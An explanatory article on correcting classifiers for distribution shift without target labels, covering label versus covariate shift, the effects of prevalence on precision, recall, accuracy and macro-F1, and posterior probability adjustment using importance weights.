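# Correcting a Classifier for Distribution Shift Without Labels from the Target Population

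## The problem and the assumptions that make it solvable

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as a chest X-ray to "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Developers fit it to labelled examples, which are inputs whose correct class someone has already recorded. The usual guarantees about its accuracy assume that later inputs come from the same population as those examples, but often they don't. For example, hospitals admit different kinds of patients, and the prevalence of many diseases changes with the seasons. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift, or dataset shift.

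Developers often cannot retrain a classifier on a new population because they have no labels from it. A hospital may have this week's X-rays but wait months for confirmed diagnoses, or never get them. The developers have only the old labelled data, a classifier fitted to it, and new unlabelled inputs. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia model trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, the same model flags 5% of the week's patients. Since the model is the same, the mix of X-rays must have changed. The true share of patients with pneumonia is harder to determine, but Lipton and colleagues suspect it is more than 5%, because a model fitted when the disease was rare should underestimate its probability in doubtful cases.

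### The quantities involved

The source is the population that supplied the labelled examples. The target is the population where the classifier is now in use, and only inputs are available from it. Here x denotes an input and y its class, while p denotes probabilities in the source and q probabilities in the target.

The class proportions p(y) are the shares of the classes in the source; for a disease, doctors speak of prevalence. The distribution of inputs within a class, p(x|y), gives the frequency of each input among members of class y. The posterior probability p(y|x) runs the other way: it is the probability of a class given the input, and many classifiers output an estimate of it as a score. Bayes' rule connects the three:

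p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(x), the overall frequency of the input, is the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all classes.

Suppose we predict whether a person has a disease from a single yes-or-no input, whether they cough. In the source population, 10% of people are ill, and 80% of ill people cough, compared with 20% of well people. Coughing ill people make up 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the population and coughing well people 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%, so 26% of people cough. The probability that a person who coughs is ill is 0.08/0.26, or 0.31. For a person who doesn't cough, it is 0.02/0.74, about 0.03.

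A confusion matrix is a table of how often each predicted class occurs together with each true class. If a classifier flags everyone who coughs, its confusion matrix on the source has four entries: 8% flagged and ill, 18% flagged and well, 2% unflagged and ill, 72% unflagged and well.

A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. One that outputs 0.31 for coughers and 0.03 for everyone else is calibrated on the source, since about 31% of coughers and 3% of the others are ill. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses a strict version for many classes: among all inputs given the same list of class probabilities, each class must occur with exactly the frequency listed for it. Calibration is weaker than being right about each input. A classifier that gives everyone in the example a score of 0.10 is perfectly calibrated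 on the source, but it is useless for telling who is ill.

### What unlabelled inputs leave open

Now suppose that 50% of people in the target cough. Nobody has diagnosed them. How many are ill?

If a is the probability of illness among the target's coughers and b is the probability among the rest, the ill share of the target is 0.5a + 0.5b. The unlabelled data show that half the target coughs, but they put no limit on a or b, each of which can be anything from 0 to 1. Perhaps nobody is ill and half the town is coughing from wood smoke, or perhaps everybody is ill. Surveying more people would only make the 50% estimate more precise.

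Lipton and colleagues state that the task is impossible without assumptions about how the populations differ, and Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, says the same of predicting either the target labels or their overall distribution. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, quantify the effect of not knowing how the populations differ on prediction sets, which list every plausible class instead of a single one. A good set is short but contains the true class at a promised rate for members of every class.

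The proof constructs two target populations with identical inputs and the same source. In one region, the same inputs belong to a certain class in both populations. In a second region, where the classifier's scores fit that class badly, only one population has any members of the class. A method without target labels must produce the same sets for both populations. To meet its guarantee in the population that has those members, it must add the class to many sets in the second region, and those additions are unnecessary in the other population. This is a worst case. Methods without target labels can work well on particular shifts, but none can work well on all of them.

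We need an assumption that rules out most of the candidate populations before we look at the target data. The two most common assumptions in the literature give very different answers for the coughing town.

### Label shift, covariate shift and concept shift

Under label shift, the class proportions change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same: q(x|y) = p(x|y). Other names for it are prior shift and target shift. In the example, the ill still cough 80% of the time and the well 20%; there are simply more ill people or fewer. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) puts the general case as two mixtures of the same ingredients, one ingredient per class, in different proportions. For the coughing town the mixture gives one equation:

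0.8 q(ill) + 0.2 (1 − q(ill)) = 0.5

Its solution is q(ill) = 0.5, so half the target population is ill. By Bayes' rule, the probability of being ill becomes 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.80 for someone with a cough and 0.20 for someone without one. The importance weight of a class, w(y) = q(y)/p(y), is 5 for the ill and 0.56 for the well.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each class given the input does not, so q(y|x) = p(y|x). A person in the target population is still ill with probability 0.308 if they cough and 0.027 if they don't. Illness is somewhat more common because more people cough, with a rate of 0.5 × 0.308 + 0.5 × 0.027 = 0.167, or about 17%. The importance weight now depends on the input and equals q(x)/p(x), which is 1.92 for a cough and 0.68 for no cough.

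| Per 10,000 people | Source | Target under label shift | Target under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, coughing | 800 | 4,000 | 1,538 |
| Ill, not coughing | 200 | 1,000 | 135 |
| Well, coughing | 1,800 | 1,000 | 3,462 |
| Well, not coughing | 7,200 | 4,000 | 4,865 |
| All coughers | 2,600 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Probability that a cougher is ill | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

Without diagnoses, we can observe only how many people cough in the target population, and that number is the same in both target columns. The number of ill people differs by a factor of three between the columns, and someone who coughs is probably ill in one column and probably well in the other. The two assumptions cannot both hold here. In the covariate-shift column, 92% of the ill and 42% of the well cough, so the symptoms within each class have changed, which cannot happen under label shift. Because both columns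 fit the unlabelled data, no computation on that data can show which is correct. Garg and colleagues make the general point that several assumptions may fit the same observations and call for different actions.

Concept shift is an arbitrary change in the relation between input and class, p(y|x) or p(x|y), that follows neither pattern. Label shift also changes p(y|x), but the new class proportions determine exactly how. A new strain that causes fever instead of a cough would be an example of concept shift, and so would the wood smoke. The names of these shifts are less settled than the formulas. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected published definitions and found one in which p(y|x) changes under covariate shift, the reverse of the common usage. Their own definition of concept shift is narrower than the one above,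 since it holds p(x) or p(y) fixed while the relation changes. They considered shifts that change both the relation and that distribution "impossible to solve".

### Causal direction as a guide

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, proposed using the direction of causation to justify choosing one column of the table over the other. They assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect contains no information about how often each cause occurs, so a change in those frequencies gives no reason to expect the mechanism to change. Their example is gene splicing, the cutting and rejoining of genetic messages in the cell. Its basic machinery may well be the same across species whose genomes differ a great deal.

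The kind of shift depends on whether the input x causes the class y or the class causes the input. If x causes y, the mechanism is p(y|x), which stays the same when the distribution of inputs changes. This is covariate shift. If y causes x, the mechanism is p(x|y), which stays the same when the class proportions change. This is label shift. Schölkopf and colleagues call predicting a cause from its effect anticausal, and they regard it as ubiquitous in machine learning. In handwriting recognition, for instance, a person intends to write a 7 and moves their hand to write it, so the class causes the image.

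In diagnosis from symptoms, too, the label causes the input. Diseases cause coughs, so the natural reading of the coughing town is the label-shift column, in which an outbreak has made half the people ill. The covariate-shift column becomes the natural one if we keep every number but change the input from "coughs" to "works in the dusty mine", because the input then causes the illness. If the mine hires until half the town works there, a miner's risk should stay at 0.31, and about 17% of the town will be ill.

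The causal direction also determines whether unlabelled inputs can improve a prediction. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that when x causes y, the distribution of the inputs contains no information about p(y|x), so extra unlabelled inputs do not help estimate it. When y causes x, they can help. A reanalysis of results from three earlier studies supported this claim, and Schölkopf's later survey, *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), repeats it. In the example, learning that half the town coughs raises the probability for a cougher from 0.31 to 0.80, while learning that half the town works in the mine leaves a miner's probability unchanged.

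A classifier may still need correction under covariate shift. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that a model fitted to finite data may be a simple function that is accurate where source inputs are dense and poor where target inputs are dense. Giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target can help, but Ben David, Lu and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that this remedy is unreliable on its own. There are pairs of tasks that cannot be distinguished from the input data alone, and reweighting greatly improves learning in one and badly damages it in the other. They consider covariate shift a rather weak assumption that must be combined with others.

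The causal argument covers only one cause and one effect with no hidden common influence. A patient's record contains both causes of disease (age, smoking) and effects of it (cough, fever), so covariate shift and label shift may occur together. People can also disagree about which variable is the cause. Moreno-Torres and colleagues class credit-card fraud as a problem where the input determines the class, because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. But one could equally say that a thief's intention to defraud causes the strange purchases, which would make label shift the better starting point.

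### Detecting, estimating and correcting

Lipton and colleagues distinguish between detecting a shift, estimating its size, and correcting the classifier for it.

A small sample is often enough to detect a shift. If the cough rate in the target were still 26%, the rate in a sample of 100 people would typically differ from that figure by about 4 percentage points, so a sample rate of 50% leaves little doubt that something has changed. Identifying what changed requires an assumption. So does inferring from a steady cough rate that the population is unchanged, because concept shift can alter who is ill without altering how many people cough. The inference is valid under label shift if the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible, since Lipton and colleagues prove that the class proportions have then changed if and only if the frequencies of the predicted classes have. With two classes, the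 matrix is invertible exactly when the classifier flags the ill at a different rate from the well.

Estimation, which some authors call quantification, means finding the new class proportions or, equivalently, the weights w(y). In the example, one equation was enough to find that 50% are ill because the two cough rates were given. In practice, these rates are estimated from a finite sample and have errors.

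Correction changes the classifier's predictions, here raising a cougher's probability of illness from 0.31 to 0.80. A doctor who treats whenever illness is more likely than not would treat no coughers on the source figures and all of them on the corrected ones, so using the classifier unchanged would leave the ill coughers untreated. Not everyone needs every task. A health authority that wants to know how many beds to prepare can stop after estimating the prevalence, and a clinic that already knows the local prevalence from a survey can go straight to the correction.

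### The support condition

Besides label shift, the correction requires every class that occurs in the target to occur in the source; that is, p(y) > 0 wherever q(y) > 0. Otherwise the denominator of w(y) is zero, and there are no labelled examples to show what the missing class looks like.

Suppose the source data come from a winter clinic with no hay fever, and in the target population 10% of people are ill, 40% have hay fever and 50% are well. If hay fever makes 80% of its sufferers cough, the cough rate is 0.08 + 0.32 + 0.10 = 50%, the same as before. The label-shift equation still returns 50% ill, five times the true share, and the error can't be detected from the cough data.

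Garg and colleagues make a slightly stronger assumption, that every class makes up at least some fixed minimum share of the source. Tasche states the general condition, for inputs and classes together, that any event with probability zero in the source must also have probability zero in the target, and calls this a rather strong assumption. For covariate shift, only the condition on inputs matters. For example, a source with no miners provides no evidence about a miner's risk.

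A class that occurs only in the source can also cause errors, unless someone knows that its weight in the target is zero. Liu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, trained a classifier on a patient cohort labelled with six tumour subtypes, including claudin-low, which made up 9.5% of the training patients. They then applied it to two cohorts labelled under a five-subtype standard without claudin-low, so every claudin-low prediction counted as an error. Removing claudin-low from the possible outputs, without retraining, raised accuracy from 73.76% to 79.74% in one cohort and from 63.16% to 68.42% in the other.

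Liu and colleagues also checked whether the unlabelled predictions could have shown that the claudin-low class was missing. A standard method for estimating class proportions still gave it a share of 7.5%, and a detector built to find missing classes also failed. The cohorts may have contained the same kinds of tumour, since pathologists using the shorter list may give the same tumour the name of a similar class. Liu and colleagues concluded that the list of possible classes has to come from a cohort's documentation.

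## What uncorrected use does to recall, precision and accuracy

An uncorrected classifier keeps its old threshold in the new population. If only the class proportions have changed, some of its error rates stay the same as on the source population, and short formulas give the change in the others.

### The metrics as functions of the class proportions

A classifier sorts cases into two classes, positive (ill) and negative (well), by flagging as positive every case whose score exceeds a fixed threshold. Recall, R, is the share of positives that it flags, which doctors call sensitivity. The false-positive rate, F, is the share of negatives that it flags, and 1 − F is the specificity. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive. Accuracy is the share of all cases that it classifies correctly.

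R is the sum of p(x|positive) over all inputs above the threshold, so it does not depend on how common positives are. Label shift leaves p(x|positive) unchanged, so R is the same in the target. The same argument holds for F, with negatives in place of positives. Prati and Ribeiro de Faria (2026) prove both statements in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*. They treat recall and specificity as the basic coordinates because every other two-class measure is a function of these two and the share of positives.

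Precision and accuracy do depend on the class proportions. Of all cases in the target, a share q(pos) R are positive and flagged, and a share q(neg) F are negative and flagged. So

precision = q(pos) R / (q(pos) R + q(neg) F)

accuracy = q(pos) R + q(neg) (1 − F)

The first formula is easier to use as odds, meaning the number of positives for each negative:

odds that a flagged case is positive = [q(pos)/q(neg)] × [R/F]

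The first factor depends only on the population and the second only on the classifier. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) considers a classifier with 90% recall and 90% precision on a test set in which 80% of cases are positive. In a population where only 20% are positive, the population odds fall from 4 to 1/4, a factor of 16, so the odds that a flagged case is positive fall from 9 to 9/16, and precision falls to 0.36. The classifier already had a false-positive rate of 40% on the test set: in every 100 cases, it flagged 72 of the 80 positives and 8 of the 20 negatives. The test set had too few negatives for this to reduce precision much.

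Accuracy is an average of recall and specificity, weighted by the class proportions. If specificity is higher than recall, accuracy rises as positives become rarer, even though precision falls.

### Two overlapping classes

Let the input x be a single number, such as a blood test result. Among positives it follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, written N(1,1), and among negatives it follows N(−1,1). The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is −(x − 1)²/2 + (x + 1)²/2 = 2x, so Bayes' rule gives

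log [p(pos|x)/p(neg|x)] = log [p(pos)/p(neg)] + 2x

The most accurate rule flags x when a positive is more likely than a negative, which is when the right-hand side exceeds zero. The best cut-off on x is therefore ½ log [p(neg)/p(pos)], which is 0 if half the population is positive and ½ log 9 = 1.10 if 10% is. Both cut-offs correspond to the usual default of flagging x when its predicted probability of being positive is above 0.5.

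| Positives in the target | Cut-off on x | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.10 (uncorrected, from a 10% source) | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0 (best for this target) | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0 (uncorrected, from a 50% source) | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 1.10 (best for this target) | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

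The first two rows describe an outbreak. Developers fitted the classifier where 10% of people were positive, and now half are. Recall was already 0.46 on the source, which made sense there because lowering the cut-off from 1.10 to 0 would have found 38 more positives per 1,000 cases but added 127 false alarms. On the target, the same change finds 190 more positives per 1,000 cases and adds 70 false alarms. The uncorrected classifier misses more than half of the positives, though it could find 84% of them with the lower cut-off, and its accuracy falls from 0.93 on the source to 0.72. The August pneumonia model of Lipton and colleagues, still in use in January, has the same problem.

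The last two rows show a shift in the opposite direction, which is common because developers often balance their training data when one class is rare. Precision drops from 0.84 on the source to 0.37 on the target, so 63% of the flags are false. The best cut-off would have doubled the precision. Accuracy stays at 0.84 because it is an average of recall and specificity, weighted by class frequency, and the two are equal at this cut-off. A developer who watched only accuracy would miss the drop in precision.

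A classifier trained on a population with fewer positives than the target loses recall, and one trained on a population with more positives loses precision, compared with what the same scores could achieve. Moving the cut-off recovers the whole loss here, because x separates the two classes as well as it did before.

### Measured losses

Measuring the effect of prevalence alone requires a source and a target that differ only in prevalence. Godau, in *Lifelong Machine Learning for Biomedical Image Classification*, constructed such pairs from 30 medical tasks, including X-rays, brain scans and endoscopy images. For each task, Godau trained a neural network with equal sampling of the classes and set aside a balanced test set. Godau then tested the network on a second set in which the ratio of the largest class to the smallest rose in steps from 1 to 10. Images of each class came from the same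 pool throughout, so label shift held, apart from sampling noise.

The networks' predicted probabilities drifted further from the observed frequencies as the ratio grew. The journal version of this work, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), concluded that ignoring the shift can badly damage calibration, the choice of threshold and the estimate of performance. A wrong performance estimate is a problem even if the threshold happens to be tolerable for patients, because a hospital that relies on the developers' test score will expect the wrong number of errors.

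A ratio of 10 is small for screening. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in computer-aided detection (CADe) for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. Eleven teams submitted classifiers to find early cancerous growth in endoscope images, and the organisers compared the classifiers' precision at 90% recall.

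On the full test set, where 12% of images showed a growth, the best team's precision was 0.32. The organisers then resampled the same images to 100 normal ones for each growth, a ratio they consider realistic for routine surveillance. Precision fell to 0.035, or about 28 false alarms for each true detection, and no team exceeded 0.04. Label shift accounts for nearly all of the fall. A precision of 0.32 at 12% prevalence implies a false-positive rate of about 0.27, and using that rate in the formula at 100 to 1 gives a precision of 0.033.

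This classifier did reasonably well by the usual measure, AUC, which is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. Its AUC was 0.92 on the full test set. The two-Gaussian example also has an AUC of 0.92, but its precision would be 0.037 at 90% recall in a population with 100 negatives per positive.

Other medical teams calculate the effect instead of measuring it. *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence* (2025) tested a model for spotting tumours that would light up under a contrast agent, with a recall of 0.915 and a specificity of 0.744. In the test set, 89.4% of patients had such a tumour and precision was 0.968. If only 10% had one, precision would be 0.284. Negative results would become more reliable, with 98.8% of unflagged patients truly negative, compared with 51% in the test set. *Calibrated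 selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) gives a similar range for its biopsy recommendations, with a precision of 95% if 70% of nodules are malignant and 29% if 5% are. These calculated figures are reliable only if recall and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, could check that assumption because they had the true labels for a detector in actual use. The detector scanned S&P 500 futures prices for the jumps that follow economic announcements. It had run on three lists of candidate times, and official calendars showed which candidates were real announcements. Real announcements made up 100% of the first list, 82% of the second and 10.5% of the third, and the detector's precision was 1.00, 0.91 and 0.18 respectively.

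The detector had a serious fault. It accepted any two-minute price move larger than ten times the typical one-second move, but noise alone adds up to about eleven times the one-second figure over 120 seconds, so 36% of uneventful windows passed. The first list could not reveal this because it contained no uneventful windows, and precision on it would have been perfect at any false-positive rate. Averaging the precision on the first two lists would have predicted 0.955 for the third, where the measured precision was 0.183. The formula, with the third list's own recall and prevalence, gives 0.177. Recall also fell, from 90% of the real announcements on the first list to about two thirds on the other two.

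Prevalence can also change which of two classifiers is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several detectors. If 1% of images are synthetic, the single detector has a precision of 0.57 and the ensemble 0.13, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high. The ensemble's slightly higher recall is worth having where synthetic images are common, but a platform that used the ensemble to scan ordinary posts would mostly be reviewing false alarms.

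### Accuracy at extreme shifts, and macro-F1

One team in the endoscopy competition reported 97.25% accuracy on images it had held back from training, but its classifier missed a third of the growths. Only about 5% of the images showed a growth, so a classifier that flagged nothing would have been about 95% accurate.

The two-Gaussian example shows how far this can go. Keep the cut-off of 1.10 and let the share of positives fall from 10% to 1%. Accuracy rises from 93.0% to 97.7%, while precision collapses from 0.74 to 0.21. And at 1% positives, two rules that find hardly anyone are more accurate still:

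| Rule, with 1% positives | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | undefined | 99.00% | 0.50 |
| Cut-off 2.30 (the most accurate) | 0.10 | 0.67 | 99.05% | 0.58 |
| Cut-off 1.10 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 97.69% | 0.64 |

The most accurate cut-off misses 90% of the positives and is only 0.05 percentage points more accurate than labelling every case negative. Accuracy counts a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad, and when positives are this rare, it depends almost entirely on avoiding false alarms. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, object to this equal weighting in medicine, where the two errors are seldom equally serious. They add that comparing accuracies from samples with different prevalences is generally not meaningful.

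Macro-F1 is the usual companion to accuracy for this reason. It takes the F1 of each class, which is the harmonic mean of that class's precision and recall, and averages these scores, so that a class with 1% of the cases counts as much as one with 99%. For two classes,

macro-F1 = ½ [F1(pos) + F1(neg)]

In *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019) report F1 as well as accuracy when they test their correction. Both are needed because a correction that aims at accuracy can improve it while doing worse on rare classes. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), for example, adapting a classifier to heavily shifted class proportions raised accuracy and average precision but greatly lowered recall averaged over the classes.

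However, label shift does affect macro-F1, because F1 includes precision, which depends on the class proportions. With the same classifier and the cut-off fixed at 1.10, macro-F1 in the example is 0.70 at 50% positives, 0.76 at 10% and 0.64 at 1%. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) warns that this makes macro-F1 unreliable for comparing datasets with different class ratios. Its alternative, balanced accuracy, is the plain average of recall over the classes. Label shift doesn't change recall, so balanced accuracy in the example is 0.72 at every prevalence. But it is 0.72 even when four out of five flags are false, and Jaspers and colleagues point out that it can overstate how useful a screening tool is.

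A fixed threshold can also distort a comparison between two models on the same target. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), the target population for a diabetes task had more positives than the source. At the standard threshold of 0.5, a new method beat the baseline by 0.089 in F1, but only because it flagged a different number of people. The advantage disappeared once the baseline's threshold was also chosen on source data. The new method did not improve AUC, which depends only on how the scores rank the cases and so cannot show that a threshold is in the wrong place.

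The field has been slow to change its habits. Godau ran a word search on the publications that cite the medical datasets in the 30-task study. On average across the datasets, 86.7% of the publications mention accuracy, 43.2% mention F1, 4.9% mention balanced accuracy, and only 13.9% mention calibration in any form. A word search is crude evidence, but accuracy is mentioned far more often than balanced accuracy or calibration.

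### When recall and the false-positive rate move too

With three or more classes, label shift preserves less than it does with two. What stays fixed is each row of the confusion matrix taken as a proportion: of the true members of class k, the share that the classifier assigns to each class. Recall is one entry of that row, so it doesn't change. The false-positive rate of a class j, by contrast, pools the members of all the other classes, and it depends on how many of each there are:

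F(j) = sum over k ≠ j of [q(k)/(1 − q(j))] × (share of class k that the classifier assigns to j)

Prati and Ribeiro de Faria give an example with three classes, which we can picture as flu, hay fever and no illness. The classifier mistakes a quarter of hay fever cases for flu but never labels a healthy person as having flu. At first, half the people have flu, a quarter have hay fever and a quarter are healthy. In pollen season, the hay fever share rises to three eighths and the healthy share falls to one eighth. Although the classifier and the share of flu stay the same, specificity for flu falls from 7/8 to 13/16 and precision from 6/7 to 4/5.

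The same thing can happen unnoticed in a two-class problem. If the labels are only "flu" and "not flu", the second class is a mixture of healthy people and hay fever sufferers, and pollen season changes the mixture. Label shift then holds for the three detailed classes but not for the two that the developers recorded. This is why *AI4X Roadmap* requires, in its exercise, that age, sex, ancestry and disease stage be similar in the test set and in use. The thyroid study likewise cautions that its calculated precisions do not establish performance for a different mix of cases.

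Under covariate shift, recall can change even with two simple classes. In the town with the dusty mine, a miner's risk of illness is 0.31 and everyone else's is 0.03. If the classifier flags all miners and 26% of people work in the mine, recall is 0.80 and the false-positive rate is 0.20. If the mine hires until half the town works there, recall rises to 0.92 and the false-positive rate to 0.42. If it shrinks to 5% of the town, recall falls to 0.37 and the false-positive rate to 0.04. Recall falls because most of the ill are now outside the mine, where the classifier never flags anyone.

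Precision is 0.31 in all three cases while recall varies, the reverse of what happens under label shift. Precision is constant only because every flagged person has the same risk. If the classifier flagged people by years of exposure to dust, its precision would be the average risk among those above the threshold, which would be higher in a town with more veteran miners. A clinic that wrongly assumed label shift in the shrunken mining town would believe it was still finding 80% of the ill, when it was finding fewer than 40%.

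## Adjusting predicted probabilities when the target class proportions are known

If only the class proportions have changed, a clinic that knows the new prevalence from a survey can correct its classifier's predicted probabilities with arithmetic, without retraining.

### Deriving the correction

The clinic wants the target posterior q(y|x), and the classifier supplies an estimate of the source posterior p(y|x). Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, start from Bayes' rule, solved for the distribution of inputs within a class, once for each population:

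p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y)

q(x|y) = q(y|x) q(x) / q(y)

Under label shift the two left-hand sides are equal, so the right-hand sides are equal too. Rearranging for the target posterior gives

q(y|x) = [p(x)/q(x)] × w(y) × p(y|x)

The factor p(x)/q(x) looks like a problem, since nobody has measured how common each possible input is. But it is the same for every class, and the target probabilities of all the classes must sum to one, which determines it:

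q(y|x) = w(y) p(y|x) / [sum over all classes k of w(k) p(k|x)]

The posterior correction multiplies each predicted probability by the importance weight of its class, then divides by the sum of these products. For a cougher in the coughing town, the products are 0.308 × 5 = 1.54 for ill and 0.692 × 0.556 = 0.38 for well. They add up to 1.92, so the corrected probability of being ill is 1.54/1.92 = 0.80, which matches the earlier result from Bayes' rule. The sum is also q(x)/p(x), the factor by which coughing has become more common.

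With two classes, the formula is simpler in odds, because the total cancels:

target odds = source odds × w(pos)/w(neg)

In the two-Gaussian example, with 10% positives in the source and 50% in the target, w(pos) is 5 and w(neg) is 0.556, so the correction multiplies the odds of the positive class by 9.

| Input x | Source probability of being positive | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
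| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

A corrected probability exceeds 0.5 exactly when the source probability exceeds 0.1, so a developer can get the same classifications by leaving the scores alone and lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. Both methods move the cut-off on x from 1.10 to 0, which restores the recall and accuracy of the best rule for this target, both 0.84. If the source is balanced and the target has 10% positives, the correction divides the odds by 9 and the threshold rises to 0.9.

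Some classifiers, including most neural networks, compute a raw score for each class and turn the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. For these classifiers, multiplying a probability by w(y) is the same as adding log w(y) to the raw score, here +1.61 for positive and −0.59 for negative. The deep-learning literature calls this logit adjustment, and *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) gives the formula for arbitrary target proportions.

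With two classes, the corrected probability rises whenever the source probability does, so the ranking of cases and the AUC stay the same. With more classes, both can change. Suppose 20% of the source population has flu, 10% has hay fever and 70% is healthy, and that in pollen season the shares are 20%, 40% and 40%. The weights for flu, hay fever and healthy are then 1, 4 and 0.57.

| | Flu | Hay fever | Healthy |
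|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A, source | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Patient A, corrected | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Patient B, source | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Patient B, corrected | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

The correction changes the most probable class for both patients. B's diagnosis goes from healthy to flu, even though flu is no more common than before, because healthy people have become rarer. A was more likely than B to have flu before the correction but is less likely after it, so no new threshold on the flu score alone could reproduce the correction.

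### Case-control studies and the intercept

Statisticians worked out a form of this correction in the 1970s because they often distort the class proportions of their data on purpose. In a case-control study, researchers recruit similar numbers of people with and without a disease, since a random sample would contain too few patients. Economists use the same design, which they call choice-based sampling, when they survey people according to the option they chose, for example to get enough buyers of a product with a small market share.

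*Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) recommends sampling by outcome to study wars. Its dataset has one entry for each pair of countries in each year since the Second World War, and only 1,042 of the 303,814 entries (0.34%) are wars. A researcher who keeps all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs loses little information and can save up to 99% of the variable cost of collecting data. However, a model fitted to such a sample greatly overstates the probability of war.

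For logistic regression, this is easy to repair. The model assumes that the log odds are a straight-line function of the inputs, an intercept plus a slope times x. The two-Gaussian example already has this form, with log odds of log [p(pos)/p(neg)] + 2x. The class proportions appear only in the intercept, which is −2.20 with 10% positives and 0 with 50%, while the slope is 2 in both cases. King and Zeng accordingly leave the fitted slopes alone and subtract from the fitted intercept

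log { [q(neg)/q(pos)] × [p(pos)/p(neg)] }

With 1,042 wars and 1,042 peaceful pairs in the sample, this comes to log 290.6 = 5.67. If the fitted model gives a pair of countries a 50% probability of war, the corrected probability is 0.34%, and a prediction of 90% becomes about 3%.

According to King and Zeng, epidemiologists usually credit the result to Prentice and Pyke (1979). Econometricians credit Manski and Lerman (1977), in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*, who credited an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, later proved the two-class formula for true probabilities, whatever the learning method. Elkan found it remarkable that a classifier learned from one population could be used on another, since almost all machine learning research assumed a single population.

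The intercept shortcut works for far fewer models than the general formula. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) cites a proof by Kagan that, among models of this type, it works only for the logistic one. Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden (2006), in *The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples*, simulated Swiss travellers, 13.4% of whom chose the train, and drew samples in which 60% had. They fitted a nested logit, a choice model that groups similar options, without accounting for the sampling. Most of its parameter estimates were significantly wrong, including some that an intercept correction would not change. The posterior correction can't fix such a model either, because its fitted probabilities are already wrong for the sample.

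### Accuracy, costs and macro-F1

Choosing the class with the highest corrected probability gives the highest accuracy on the target population. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021) state maximizing accuracy as their aim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*. They trained an image classifier on 100 equally common classes and tested it on a mixture in which a few classes dominated. Correcting the probabilities with the true target proportions raised accuracy from 63.8% to 69.1%. In the same experiment with 365 types of scene, accuracy rose from 58.2% to 88.1%.

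Some of that gain comes from missing more cases of classes that have become rare. When the two-Gaussian classifier moves from a balanced source to a target with 10% positives, the correction cuts recall from 0.84 to 0.46. With 1% positives, the correction produces the most accurate rule of the previous section, which misses 90% of positives. The probabilities behind that rule are correct, but whether the rule is acceptable depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

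Elkan's answer is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. If correct decisions cost nothing, that means flagging a case when

q(pos|x) > C(FP) / [C(FP) + C(FN)]

where C(FP) is the cost of a false alarm and C(FN) the cost of a miss. Equal costs give the usual threshold of 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.1. In the example with a balanced source and 10% positives in the target, a corrected probability of 0.1 corresponds to a source probability of 0.5, so the shift and the costs cancel and the uncorrected classifier is already the best one. Developers who balance their training data sometimes want exactly this effect. Elkan advises them to leave the data as they are and apply the costs to the probabilities, which keeps the two adjustments separate.

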